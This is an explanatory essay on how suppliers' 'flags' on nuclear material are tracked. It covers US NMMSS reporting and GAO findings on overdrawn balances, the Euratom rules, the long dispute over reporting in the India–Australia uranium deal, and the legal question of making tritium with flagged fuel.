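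If the plant enters code 32, for Canada alone, its report will look normal because the code is valid, the weight is right, and no other American site has reported the same shipment. Only the Canadian notice shows the Australian flag. If the staff miss the difference, the American total for Australia will be 20 tonnes too low. Hembree lists the wrong country among common reporting errors, along with missing flags, the wrong type of material and the wrong quantity.

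### The yearly inventory

Contractors at Department of Energy sites report their inventories by 30 September each year, and the NMMSS staff close the accounts by 15 November. Commercial sites report at least once a year, with the frequency depending on the material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Source Material Reporting Under International Agreements* (2003) requires any site licensed to hold more than 1,000 kg of uranium or thorium to file a yearly statement of its flagged natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. The NMMSS staff compare each site's figures with the system's balances, and the site corrects any differences.

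Operators can weigh their cylinders and measure the enrichment, but no instrument can show how much of the uranium is flagged. If a site's books list 400 kg as Australian and 600 kg as unflagged, weighing confirms only that 1,000 kg is there. The 400 kg figure and the matching figure in NMMSS both come from earlier Forms 741. Comparing the two will reveal a form that somebody lost or entered incorrectly, but if the flag was wrong on the form itself, both ledgers contain the same mistake.

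The opening balances have the same weakness. From 1979 NMMSS tracked foreign material with an eight-character code made up of four two-character codes for countries or organisations. Hembree says this scheme could not properly record flags that governments attached because of conversion, fabrication, storage or equipment. Sites reported natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium by where the material had been mined, which no longer matched what the United States had promised to report. Both practices changed on 1 October 2003, when sites began to report by flag and the government told each site its opening flagged balances. Later comparisons between a site's books and NMMSS would not reveal an error in those opening balances.

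The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also expected the change to cut sites' yearly filings of Form 741 by 855, from about 36,500, because sites would no longer have to report foreign uranium that carried no flag.

Keeping a separate balance for each flag slows reporting. Martyn writes that sites submit their material balance reports late because they have to reconcile every code first, and that corrections cause trouble for both fabricators and utilities. The order in which forms arrive can also create a discrepancy. If one site reports a receipt before the other has reported the shipment, someone may have to file an extra form to reconcile the records.

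### National totals and the partner's books

NMMSS adds up the sites' balances to produce a report for each partner. When Hembree gave his presentation, Australia, Canada, Euratom and Japan received monthly and annual reports, and five other partners received fewer. Most reports list flagged material by type, but Japan's are organised by equipment.

The arrangements with Australia, Canada and Euratom call for national figures rather than figures for each site, and the same is generally true of other partners. GAO does not explain why, but there are plausible reasons. The government made the promise, so the supplier needs to check the national total. Sites may also swap flags with each other without asking the supplier, so a list by site would soon be out of date. Such a list would also show where plutonium and enriched uranium are stored and how much stock each company has.

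A partner can check a national total by starting with the previous year's figure, adding imports, subtracting exports, and allowing for enrichment and for changes in reactors. Australia knows what it has shipped directly to the United States, but for uranium that went through Canada it has to compare Canada's export figure with the American import figure. In the example above, Canada would report that 20 tonnes had left its Australian account, but the American report would not include them. Australia could then ask the NMMSS staff, who also investigate inquiries from partners, about the discrepancy.

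Some differences are not errors. If the cylinders leave Canada on 28 December and arrive on 3 January, neither country will include them in its year-end stock. This kind of comparison also requires a partner that reports by flag, which became a problem with India.

Hembree's presentation gives the totals for the four main partners at the end of 2012:

| Flag on material in the United States | Enriched uranium (tonnes) | Uranium-235 in it (tonnes) | Natural uranium (tonnes) | Depleted uranium (tonnes) | Plutonium (tonnes) |
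|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5,399 | 89 | 10,418 | 61,703 | 54 |
| Canada | 16,070 | 227 | 3,164 | 153,249 | 156 |
| Euratom | 11,395 | 204 | 65 | 2,125 | 109 |
| Japan | 1,918 | 31 | 1 | 102 | 18 |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total, because material with both an Australian and a Euratom flag should appear in both rows.

National totals can also show whether the accounts are plausible. The enriched uranium in each row averages 1.4% to 1.8% uranium-235, well below the 3% to 5% in fresh fuel, so most of it must already have been in a reactor. In every row, plutonium weighs 0.9% to 1.0% as much as enriched uranium, close to the 1.1% in Australia's worldwide figures. A much lower figure for one partner would suggest that sites had failed to carry its flag over to the plutonium. The Australian and Canadian rows contain about ten times as much depleted as enriched uranium,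 which is roughly what enrichment produces. Euratom's row has very little because most uranium with its flag was enriched in Europe before it reached the United States, and the depleted uranium stayed behind.

Australia's safeguards office (ASNO) combines the reports from all its partners into the worldwide AONM totals. At the end of 2023, the total was 238,741 tonnes. About 66,400 tonnes of this were probably mostly natural uranium and uranium still inside enrichment plants, and the rest was depleted uranium, low-enriched uranium and plutonium. ASNO has since published its report for 2024–25, so these totals are probably a year out of date.

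Neither government's totals show how often the two sets of records disagree. GAO describes the yearly comparison between NMMSS and the partners' records but does not report the number or size of the mismatches. GAO's tests covered the records of exchanges inside the United States.

### What the automatic checks catch

NMMSS runs two kinds of automatic check on every report. In 2016 it had 550 edit checks, which test whether a report is complete and properly formatted, and 74 compatibility checks, which test whether the shipper's and receiver's reports agree. For example, an edit check should reject a form with no weight, and a compatibility check should find a 500 kg shipment that the receiver recorded as 50 kg.

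GAO tested parts of these checks on all 817 flag exchanges it had counted. The two sites' reports matched in nearly every case, including on the type of material, the weight and the flag code. The auditors found problems with seven exchanges. Two of these exceeded the 5% enrichment limit, at 5.05% and 5.13%, probably because of rounding. The NMMSS staff planned a new check that would treat such exchanges as errors until the site had consulted the staff and someone had manually authorised the exchange.

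In the other five, which took place between 2004 and 2009, the two sites had given different dates. The dates are supposed to match, but NMMSS did not check them until March 2013. Officials said no mismatches had occurred since. The five were still in the data when GAO looked, so apparently nobody had run the new check on earlier records.

Seven problems in 817 exchanges is an error rate of less than 1%, and none of the seven seems to have put a supplier's material at risk. But even if the forms match, the sites may not have had the material they exchanged.

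### Overdrafts

GAO compares a negative obligation balance to writing a cheque before there is enough money in the account. A flag exchange can produce one in two ways. For example, if site A passes an Australian flag on 500 kg of enriched uranium to site B, a negative balance can arise because A has only 300 kg of flagged uranium, or because A has enough but B has only 300 kg of uranium to put the flag on.

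| Kilograms | A, flagged | A, unflagged | B, flagged | B, unflagged | Flagged at both sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, before | 300 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| First case, after | −200 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Second case, before | 600 | 200 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| Second case, after | 100 | 700 | 500 | −200 | 600 |

The combined total stays the same in both cases, so neither overdraft would show up in the national report to Australia. In the first case, Australia has lost nothing, because Site B treats 500 kg as flagged, 200 kg more than the United States owes Australia. The problem is at Site A, whose books list 1,000 kg of unflagged uranium when it has only 800 kg in stock.

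The second case is worse for Australia. Its report shows 600 kg, but only 400 kg carries the flag: 100 kg at A and all 300 kg at B. Site A may now use its 700 kg as unflagged uranium, including in fuel for making tritium. If it did, the two sites would no longer have enough uranium to keep the promise, although the report would still show 600 kg.

Of the 169 American facilities with flagged material, 17 had run a negative balance at some point between reconciliations. Fifteen were commercial sites and two belonged to the Department of Energy. Officials attributed eleven of the cases to the time reports take to arrive. A receiving site has ten days to file its report, so one that receives flags on Monday and transfers them on Tuesday can show a negative balance for more than a week, even though it had the flags.

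The other six came from business practice. Enrichment and fabrication plants sometimes had to deliver uranium with particular flags before receiving any, so they ran a negative balance for months, expecting later shipments to cover it. This is an overdraft of the first kind, which leaves the supplier's material covered as long as the flags eventually arrive.

One of the eleven cases that officials had attributed to reporting delays lasted 18 months, from February 2006 to August 2007. The facility had assigned too many foreign flags to physical shipments, so its recorded stock of flagged low-enriched uranium was negative. NMMSS reconciled its accounts with this facility twice a year, and the error remained after three reconciliations. The facility corrected it by obtaining flags in an exchange with another site.

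GAO found nothing in the agreements and administrative arrangements it reviewed about when a site could be overdrawn or for how long. Energy officials said they discouraged the practice at training sessions but did not prohibit it, and some licensees told the auditors they were unsure what was allowed. Some companies could not overdraw freely. Martyn says it can be difficult to pass on a flag when the balance is low and the next delivery has not arrived, and that sites sometimes have to receive the physical material first.

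The auditors also worried about how sites would correct an overdraft in future. A site that has accepted too many flags needs more unflagged uranium, and the American stock of unflagged low-enriched uranium was shrinking, by about 10% in a single year. Energy officials said the government would provide some from its national security stock if a site could not cover a shortfall. The department expected that stock, which it also needs for making tritium, to run out between 2038 and 2041.

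### What GAO could not check

Energy officials told GAO that no negative balance had lasted past a reconciliation since 2010. GAO could not confirm this because some of the flag data in NMMSS included later revisions, and the auditors could not compare the data across years to see which sites were overdrawn at earlier reconciliations. Correcting an entry makes the current balance more accurate, but an auditor also needs the original entry and the date of the correction to work out how long the error lasted.

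The audit also could not check exchanges between customers' accounts within a single site, because sites do not report them to NMMSS. If an enrichment plant moves an Australian flag from one customer's account to another's, the plant's Australian total stays the same, but the first customer can now take delivery of unflagged uranium. Australia's conditions still cover the same quantity, but only the plant's own records show which customer must meet them.

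### What the agencies did about the recommendations

GAO recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission state when sites may run negative balances, and that they build an early warning into NMMSS that alerts them when the stock of unflagged low-enriched uranium is particularly low. The two agencies neither agreed nor disagreed. NNSA replied that it had no authority over negative balances that arose from commercial practice before the end of a reconciliation period.

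GAO now lists both recommendations as implemented. On the first, the commission advised sites in May 2018 to take special care to avoid negative balances. In the current text, revised in August 2020, the commission accepts that reporting delays may cause them but warns that NMMSS will not reconcile a site's accounts until its foreign flags balance. Had this been enforced in 2006, the overdraft that lasted 18 months should have been found at the first reconciliation. The security administration added a report on each site's balances, contacted the sites with large flagged stocks, and planned an obligations handbook for 2020.

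The new text gives sites a reason to clear an overdraft before the accounts close. But according to GAO's summary, it does not limit the size of an overdraft between reconciliations, so a plant that reconciles once a year could still be overdrawn for months.

In response to the second recommendation, the security administration created a "facility obligations status" report in September 2017, which staff use every month to confirm balances of flagged material. The report makes it easier to notice an overdrawn site, but GAO had asked for an alert to senior officials when the national stock of unflagged uranium was low. Officials might notice a decline in the monthly report, but GAO's summary does not mention an automatic alert or a threshold.

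### Reporting in the European Union

In the EU, operators send their accounts to the European Commission, which runs Euratom's safeguards. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets the rules. It took effect on 6 July 2025 and replaced a 2005 regulation. The European Commission (2025) said a review had found the old regulation gradually becoming less effective, mostly because of changes in technology and the nuclear industry.

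European operators must put the code for each flag in their accounting records, monthly reports, yearly inventories and advance notices of imports and exports. When they mix flagged and unflagged material, they must assign the codes proportionally, including those on waste and losses. The monthly report is due by the 15th of the following month, even if nothing has changed. A shipment on 1 March may therefore not appear in an operator's report until 15 April, whereas an American shipper must report a shipment by the next working day. But the European report also gives the site's closing balance under each code, so the Commission normally gets these balances every month, while American sites may report theirs only once a year.

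Operators must also take a physical inventory every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last one. Within 30 days they report the opening stock, the changes, the closing stock in the books, the measured stock, and the difference between the last two. If they take the inventory mid-month, they must split that month's report in two at the inventory date. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) explain that this rule exists because some inventories had reached the IAEA before the matching reports of changes, which left accounts open and produced error warnings.

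If an export needs another government's consent, the regulation bars the operator from sending it until the Commission has confirmed that consent. Operators must also tell the Commission about larger exports at least eight working days before packing the material, and about larger imports at least five working days before unpacking it.

The threshold for these notices is one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material that is more useful for weapons. For plutonium, the threshold is one kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the effective weight is the actual weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so at 4% the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.04² = 625 kg. For natural uranium, the threshold is 10 tonnes. Smaller shipments to the same country also require notice if together they pass the threshold within twelve months.

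Plutonium can appear in the accounts long after it has formed. The operator must report the calculated production of plutonium and loss of uranium-235 no later than when the spent fuel leaves the reactor's material balance area, unless the Commission has set other procedures for that reactor. If an operator waits until then, a supplier's figure for flagged plutonium will leave out plutonium still in that area.

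Plants that handle material with many flags can apply for "pool accounting", which reduces the work of matching a code to each batch. The operator gives all the material in the pool a single code in its inventories and sends the Commission a monthly total for each flag. The Commission decides each application separately, and the operator must still follow equivalence and proportionality. The regulation does not require the monthly figures to show which customer has which flags, so exchanges between customers in a pool may be as hard for outsiders to follow as those at an American plant.

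The EU collects more information about exchanges between sites. Since 16 December 2025, operators have had to request them on a standard form that gives each batch's weight, enrichment and chemical composition, the reason for the exchange, and the intended use of the material afterwards. Officials may let operators supply the batch and container numbers later. Officials receive the other details before the exchange, so they can compare the quantities with each site's latest reported balance and refuse an exchange that would overdraw it. Operators will use the old formats for monthly reports and yearly inventories until new ones apply on 16 October 2028.

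Flag codes can disappear from the records when material becomes waste. Operators do not have to keep the codes on material declared as "retained waste", even though the regulation defines this as retrievable material that is not recoverable "for the time being". They must tell the Commission at least 200 days before processing such waste to recover nuclear material. The regulation does not specify how an operator should then work out which flags the recovered material carries.

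## When the buyer will not report by flag

A supplier can reconcile its accounts with a partner's only if the partner reports separate figures for that supplier's flag. India has resisted this. Hibbs (2015) reported in *India's Bilateral Obligations* that India's Department of Atomic Energy would not give Canada or the United States the data they needed to follow their flagged material through Indian plants. Australia had a similar problem after signing an agreement with India in 2014, and the two governments did not settle it until July 2026.

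### Two programmes in one country

India never joined the NPT, and it tested nuclear explosives in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that coordinate rules on nuclear exports, made an exception that let its members supply India's civil programme. India separated its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and accepted IAEA safeguards on the civil ones.

Some power reactors are outside those safeguards. Oak (2026) writes in *Mapping Australia in India's Broader Uranium Strategy* that eight of India's 24 power reactors are under domestic safeguards only and run on Indian uranium. India imports fuel for its reactors that are under IAEA safeguards. Uranium assigned to the wrong flag in Japan would still be under IAEA inspection, but an error in India could involve uranium that the IAEA does not inspect.

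Oak gives a technical reason for the dispute. An Indian reactor may burn uranium from several countries in the same cycle, which makes it hard to say whose uranium produced the plutonium. But most countries with several suppliers have this problem, and proportionality solves it because the operator only needs to know what went into the reactor.

According to Hibbs, India's Department of Atomic Energy already collects, for nuclear security purposes, data that would let suppliers do this tracking. He suggests that India may withhold the data because the suppliers allowed it to use their material in facilities that also produce material for weapons. If so, detailed figures could reveal something about the military work.

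### Three confidential arrangements

The tracking rules are in the administrative arrangements rather than the treaties, and none of the three governments appears to have published its arrangement with India.

| Supplier | Cooperation agreement | Administrative arrangement | What India is said to report by flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2010 | 2013 | No tracking data, according to Hibbs |
| United States | 2008 | 2015 | No tracking data, according to Hibbs |
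| Australia | Signed 2014, in force 2015 | First version 2015, workable version July 2026 | Reports that satisfy both governments; contents not public |

The United States did publish one related document, its 2010 accord with India on reprocessing American-flagged material. The 2008 agreement between the two countries required this accord before India could reprocess that material. Oak describes the accord's main condition as a dedicated reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. Australia's agreement adopts the same terms by reference. The Canadian and Kazakh agreements require only that reprocessing take place in a safeguarded facility.

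Australia keeps its arrangements with all its partners confidential, perhaps because the procedures could reveal how plants guard their material. Confidentiality also lets a buyer make a concession to one supplier without setting a public precedent for other suppliers.

But in India's case the dispute was about the confidential part. When the Australian government sent the agreement to parliament, it said that the administrative arrangement would contain the procedures for tracking Australian material separately. Hibbs reported that negotiations on those procedures had not yet begun in February 2015, shortly before the parliamentary committee's hearings. Members of parliament therefore had to assess the agreement before anyone had settled how the tracking would work.

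### What a supplier can work out without Indian figures

Hibbs wrote that Canada and the United States had to find other, "partly indirect" ways of tracking their material, but he did not describe them. The obvious sources are the supplier's own export records, which show how much uranium it sent, and estimates of how much fuel the safeguarded reactors use.

These sources leave the Canadian share of India's spent fuel very uncertain. Suppose India has a stock of 2,000 tonnes of imported uranium, 800 of them Canadian and 1,200 Kazakh, and its safeguarded reactors use 800 tonnes in a year. If India applied proportionality to the whole stock, 320 tonnes of the spent fuel would be Canadian. But operators elsewhere may choose which lots carry a flag, and if Indian operators can do the same, the Canadian share could be anything from zero to 800 tonnes. Canada would know that its flag covered at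 most 800 tonnes, but not how much of that was fresh uranium and how much was spent fuel containing plutonium.

Without figures by flag, suppliers also cannot tell whether India has promised more material than it holds. Suppose each batch has only one flag, and India owes Canada 400 tonnes, Kazakhstan 500 and Australia 300, but has only 1,000 tonnes under safeguards. IAEA inspectors could confirm the 1,000 tonnes, and each supplier could see that the stock exceeded the amount it was owed. But the promises add up to 1,200 tonnes, and someone would need the balances for all three flags to find the 200-tonne shortfall.

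### The critics' case

The best-known critic was John Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office from 1989 to 2010 and supported uranium sales to India in principle. In 2014 he wrote for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that Australia might be unable to track its uranium in India. Thomson (2014), a Labor member of parliament, summarised Carlson's submission to the parliamentary inquiry as saying that there were good reasons for an agreement with India, "but not this agreement". Carlson objected to its weaker accounting and tracking, to Australia's weaker right to see the relevant IAEA reports, and to the lack of a right to take material back after a breach.

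The accounting mattered most for reprocessing. An article in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cited Carlson's point that Australia allowed reprocessing only in the European Union and Japan, which both had to report directly to Australia. India could separate plutonium from Australian-flagged fuel without the same reporting duty. Australia would then know less about Indian plutonium than about European plutonium, although India has a weapons programme outside the NPT.

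Carlson also saw India's position as a retreat. In evidence that Hibbs quotes, he said Indian officials had asked in 2006 for the same conditions as Australia's other partners and were now asking for much less.

Kalman Robertson of the Australian National University identified a different weakness. He argued that India could load a reactor with 25% Australian-flagged uranium and 75% uranium from outside safeguards, and run it only briefly so that it produced weapons-grade plutonium. A quarter of the irradiated fuel would stay under safeguards, but India could extract plutonium for weapons from the other three quarters at an unsafeguarded plant.

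This would satisfy proportionality, because the Australian flag would cover a quarter of the fuel both before and after irradiation. Perfect reporting by flag would show no missing material, but Australian uranium would have supplied part of the fuel for a run that produced material for bombs. With a report for each reactor, Australia would at least know that its uranium was in a mixed core, which it could not learn from a national total.

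In evidence on a later bill, collected in Parliament of Australia's *Issues raised in evidence*, Carlson traced this problem to India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The "principle of pursuit", as he called it, is that safeguards should follow supplied material and every later generation of material produced from it or with it. The Australian agreement includes this principle, but Carlson argued that the IAEA agreement limits its effect by allowing India to use safeguarded material to produce unsafeguarded plutonium. He proposed that Australia limit its uranium to facilities that India had placed permanently under safeguards and listed in an annex to the IAEA agreement.

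### The governments' reply

Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, replied that protection against diversion was at least as strong in India as in other countries that buy Australian uranium. According to the Senate Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Legislation Committee (2016), the ministry relied on India's binding treaty commitments and on IAEA inspection and accounting. It also pointed out that the United States, Canada, France, Japan, Russia and others had already begun nuclear cooperation with India.

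Robert Floyd, Carlson's successor at the safeguards office, told the treaties committee that India's obligations prohibited any military use of Australian material at any time. That prohibition covers the Australian quarter of the mixed core in Robertson's example, but not the unsafeguarded uranium in the other three quarters. ASNO now describes a stricter limit, under which only India's civil facilities may use Australian uranium and IAEA safeguards apply to all of them. If all of these facilities are permanently safeguarded, Robertson's mixed core is much harder to arrange. But Carlson said India had kept several major "civilian" facilities out of permanent safeguards and could still use Australian material in them.

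The official reply is strongest on peaceful use. If Australian uranium goes only to plants where the IAEA safeguards everything, Australia does not need to know which kilograms are its own, because all of them are under inspection. Equivalence also works for this purpose, since any equal quantity in the same plants is equally protected.

The reply is weaker on Australia's other conditions. For instance, IAEA inspectors do not check whether India has asked Australia before sending Australian-flagged fuel to a third country, and Australia could not check this itself without knowing which fuel carried its flag.

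Several clauses missing from the Indian agreement would also have required figures by flag. Hibbs, drawing on Robertson, notes that the agreement has no right of return after a breach and no arbitration clause. To demand its material back, Australia would first have to know how much of it India held. If IAEA safeguards lapse, the agreement provides only for "appropriate verification measures", whereas Australia's agreements with China and Russia require equivalent safeguards.

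### The treaties committee and the 2016 law

The Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties reported on 8 September 2015 and made six recommendations. Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat, said the main one was to bring the agreement into force but approve no uranium sales until India had met certain conditions. These included an independent nuclear regulator, safety inspections that met best practice, and the separation of civil and military facilities.

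Tracking was not a main obstacle for the committee. According to New Matilda's *India nuclear deal wins partial support amidst arms race concerns* (2015), the committee said most issues about specific provisions had been resolved to its satisfaction. The Express Tribune reported that the committee thought ASNO had addressed concerns about tracking and accounting. Two Labor members, Melissa Parke and Sue Lines, added their own comments, which were more critical of the deal.

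The government replied on 11 November 2015. It agreed that the committee's conditions were important but said steps had been taken to address each of them, so exports did not need to wait. It considered the agreement's provisions on separating civil and military facilities adequate and noted that India and the IAEA had a plan for improving nuclear safety regulation. In response to the committee's question about legal advice, it said it had not sought specific advice on the clauses about consent to enrichment and did not normally disclose its legal advice. The agreement took effect two days later.

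Critics also disputed whether the exports would be lawful. Australia is a party to the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the South Pacific and lets Australia supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only if they have the safeguards that the NPT requires. Critics argued that this meant safeguards on a country's entire nuclear programme, which India does not accept.

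In November 2016 the government introduced a bill to protect the exports from challenges in Australian courts. The bill treats an official's approval as consistent with Australia's safeguards obligations if the cooperation agreement and India's IAEA agreement are in force and the official is satisfied that IAEA safeguards will apply to the exported material. The official does not have to be satisfied that India will report Australian material separately.

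Ernst Willheim, a legal scholar at the Australian National University, argued that the bill would have a direct effect only if an export breached Australia's obligations or someone alleged a breach. It could protect such an export under Australian law but could not change Australia's duties under international law. Carlson also wanted officials to confirm that safeguards would cover all later generations of material. The Senate committee rejected his amendments and recommended the bill, which became the Civil Nuclear Transfers to India Act 2016.

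The law therefore removed much of the risk that a court would stop exports because of the safeguards in India. Australia still had a policy of accounting for its flagged material, and exports still depended on a working administrative arrangement.

### What has changed since, and what India has imported

India's cabinet announced in December 2015 that its agreement with Australia had come into force together with its administrative arrangement, according to DeshGujarat's *Cabinet approves Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Australia* (2015). But Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, said in July 2026 that the governments had been unable to operate this first arrangement because they had not fully agreed on reporting, according to The Wire's *India, Australia unlock uranium trade after 11-year wait*. In the meantime, Australia sent India only a small sample shipment, in 2017, according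 to Sharma's *Australia uranium exports*.

The two prime ministers announced the new arrangement in Melbourne on 9 July 2026, after almost two years of talks. Misri said it met both sides' expectations about how the material would be supplied, handled, accounted for and reported. As of that September, neither government had explained how the accounting would work (Davenport 2026, *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium to India*). India may have agreed to report by flag, or Australia may have accepted some indirect way of tracking its uranium, as Hibbs said Canada had to. The announcement gave no quantities or delivery dates, and Australian companies still had to negotiate contracts with Indian buyers.

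Canada's arrangement has had much more uranium to cover. Its first deliveries came in late 2015, under a contract for 3,220 tonnes. Budhwar (2026), in *Securing N-Fuel Amid the India-Australia Annual Summit*, lists the uranium that India has imported under IAEA safeguards since 2008:

| Supplier | Uranium (tonnes) | Share of the listed total |
|---|---|---|
| Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan | 10,460 | 55% |
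| Cameco, Canada | 5,462 | 29% |
| TVEL, Russia | 2,222 | 12% |
| Navoiyuran, Uzbekistan | 600 | 3% |
| AREVA, France | 300 | 2% |

These figures add up to about 19,045 tonnes, some 200 tonnes more than the Indian government's total of 18,843 through 2024–25, which Budhwar also gives. Deliveries after March 2025 might explain the difference. No American company is on the list, so the American arrangement has probably had little new uranium to track.

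The list records imports but does not show how much Canadian-flagged uranium is still in storage, how much has been through a reactor, or how much plutonium it has produced. Neither Canada nor any other supplier appears to have published these figures for India.

The quantities will probably grow. India signed new long-term supply deals with Kazakhstan in February 2026 and Canada in March. According to Oak, India imports about 800 tonnes a year for its safeguarded heavy-water reactors, and this would rise to about 5,400 tonnes once the reactors under construction and in preparation are running.

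If Australian exports to India begin, ASNO's annual reports may give the first public indication of how the tracking works. If the reports include a separate figure for plutonium in used Australian fuel in India, either India will have reported it or ASNO will have estimated it, and outsiders will need an explanation of the method to know which.

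## Whether the flags restrain anyone

If India, or any other state with nuclear weapons, reported every kilogram of imported uranium by flag, the supplier could confirm that its uranium had stayed in peaceful use. The exports might still have helped the weapons programme, because a state that buys fuel abroad for its power stations can keep more of its own uranium for bombs while meeting every supplier's conditions.

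### Imports that free domestic uranium

Imagine a weapon state that mines 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year. Its power reactors need 800 tonnes, which leaves 200 for weapons. It then imports 600 tonnes of Australian-flagged uranium a year and uses all of it in the power reactors.

| Tonnes of natural uranium a year | Before imports | With imports |
|---|---|---|
| Mined at home | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Imported with an Australian flag | 0 | 600 |
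| Used in power reactors | 800 | 800 (600 flagged, 200 domestic) |
| Left for weapons | 200 | 800 |
| Weapons-grade uranium this could yield (90%, with 0.25% tails) | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Australia's accounts would balance, because all 600 tonnes went to power reactors and the flag carried over to the plutonium and the tails. Yet the state has four times as much uranium for weapons as before. Better tracking would not answer this objection, because it does not depend on where any atoms went, unlike Friends of the Earth Sydney's claim that Australian atoms reached French and British weapons.

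The state also needs enrichment capacity to use the extra uranium. Turning 600 tonnes into weapons-grade uranium takes about 640,000 units of separative work, and a state whose plants were already busy could not do it. Importing the 600 tonnes already enriched, as about 65 tonnes at 4.5%, would also help with this, because it would reduce the work the state's own plants had to do by about 450,000 units.

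The objection that imports free domestic uranium for weapons applies to the five recognised weapon states and India. In India, imports for the safeguarded reactors leave more domestic uranium for other uses, including weapons. The objection does not apply to NPT members without nuclear weapons, because the IAEA safeguards all their uranium.

### What a supplier gets anyway

One reply is that the importing government promised only to keep a quantity of uranium equal to the supplier's, and the plutonium made from it, out of weapons, and the state in the example has done that. This is a sound defence of the state's conduct, but the promise does not limit its arsenal. A supplier that wants such a limit would have to refuse to sell or ask for a different promise, such as an end to the production of weapons material.

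Imports also add nothing to an arsenal if the state already has more uranium than its weapons need. The United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964 and stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1992. It pledged in 1994 that about 174 tonnes of its stock would never again be used for any military purpose, and in 2005 it declared another 200 tonnes surplus to its weapons programme, most of which went to naval fuel. Its policy is not to enrich new uranium for warheads, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026). Foreign uranium for American power stations has therefore probably not relieved any shortage in the weapons programme. This argument is much weaker for a state that is expanding its arsenal and has few mines. It also implies that a flag on imports does little to limit weapons where uranium is plentiful.

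Suppliers gain other things from a flag, including safeguards, security standards and the right to refuse reprocessing. Going by the ratio in ASNO's figures, the example's 65 tonnes of fuel would contain about 0.7 tonnes of plutonium after use. Before the imports, the reactors ran on domestic uranium, and the state could have separated all their plutonium without asking anyone. Now it needs Australia's consent to separate about 0.7 tonnes. In return, it can make up to 3.1 tonnes more weapons-grade uranium each year. A state that wanted more bombs would probably accept that trade, since plutonium from power reactors is harder to use in weapons. But Australia would have a say over material it could not otherwise have influenced.

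### Tritium from a power reactor

The United States has had to decide how far a peaceful-use promise extends, because it makes tritium for its warheads in reactors that also supply the public with electricity. About 5.5% of tritium decays each year, so the warheads must be refilled regularly. The Department of Energy shut its last tritium-producing reactor in 1988 over safety concerns and for the next decade used tritium from dismantled warheads. In 1999 it signed an agreement with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, to make tritium at TVA's nuclear plants.

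Most American power reactors use rods containing boron to absorb neutrons. At its Watts Bar 1 reactor, TVA replaces some of these with rods containing lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs neutrons. After about 18 months, TVA removes the lithium rods and sends them to the Savannah River Site, where workers extract the tritium.

The department requires TVA to use only unflagged low-enriched uranium (LEU) in any reactor core that makes tritium, even though none of the reactor's uranium goes into a warhead, and it pays TVA the extra cost. A review by several government agencies had recommended this in 1998 to keep civil and military programmes apart. The reviewers noted that the country had ample supplies of unflagged LEU.

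That changed when USEC closed its Paducah plant in 2013. The only enrichment plant left in the country, LES in New Mexico, belongs to the European company Urenco, and everything it enriches carries a flag. No plant abroad uses American technology either.

### The legal question GAO raised

After Paducah closed, members of Congress asked whether the rule was legally necessary. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) compared the three agreements under which foreign enrichment technology can operate in the United States. The Washington Agreement of 1992 covers Urenco's plant. The Paris Agreement of 2011 covers a plant that the French company AREVA had planned to build in Idaho, and a 1999 agreement with Australia covers a laser technology called SILEX.

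The clearest restriction is in the Australian agreement, which bars the use of SILEX technology, and of material produced through it, for any military purpose. The agreement defines material to include radioactive by-products such as tritium. When the president sent it to Congress in 1999, he wrote that SILEX uranium could not be used to produce tritium.

The other two agreements have almost identical wording, and neither mentions tritium. They restrict two things to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes":

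- "special nuclear material" produced with the foreign technology, such as Urenco's enriched uranium
- further special nuclear material produced with that material, such as plutonium from a reactor that burns it

Special nuclear material in these agreements means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Tritium is none of these, so GAO found two possible readings.

On the narrow reading, the agreement bars the United States from putting Urenco's uranium in a weapon or using it to make plutonium for one, but does not stop it from using the uranium to make tritium. If the first restriction already barred every military use, the second would be unnecessary. The drafters named only one kind of product, which suggests that they did not intend to cover other products.

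On the broad reading, running a reactor to make a weapon ingredient is not a peaceful use of its fuel, whatever the ingredient is called. The second restriction then only emphasises one case. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of "peaceful" better, but its limits are unclear. GAO observed that it could arguably also cover electricity. If a power station burning flagged fuel supplied an enrichment plant, the plant's uranium might become flagged too. The question had not come up at the Paducah enrichment plant, because its electricity came from a coal-fired station.

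Urenco took the narrow view. In July 2005 its managers raised the issue with the committee through which the British, Dutch and German governments supervise the company. By Urenco's account, they argued that TVA would use the fuel mainly to make electricity and that tritium was only a by-product, and the committee placed no restriction on sales to TVA. Urenco signed contracts with TVA in 2006 and 2010. Urenco wanted the business, and State Department officials pointed out that a private company's view has no weight in interpreting a treaty. The committee's position matters more, because the United States made its promise to these three governments. If they formally agreed that tritium production was allowed, the legal objection under the Washington Agreement would largely disappear. GAO did not identify any such formal statement.

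The State Department argued mainly for consistency. American cooperation agreements bar other countries from using American-flagged material for any military purpose, and officials did not want to interpret a similar American promise to Europe more loosely. If the United States made tritium with European-flagged fuel, another country might claim the right to do the same with American-flagged fuel. Officials also feared that partners would ask for concessions on other matters, such as physical security.

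GAO did not choose between the readings. It recommended that the government reconsider the practice now that the assumption of ample supply no longer held, and either reaffirm it or study other sources. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. The practice has continued, and GAO still says uranium for national security missions must be free of foreign obligations.

### Making the stock last

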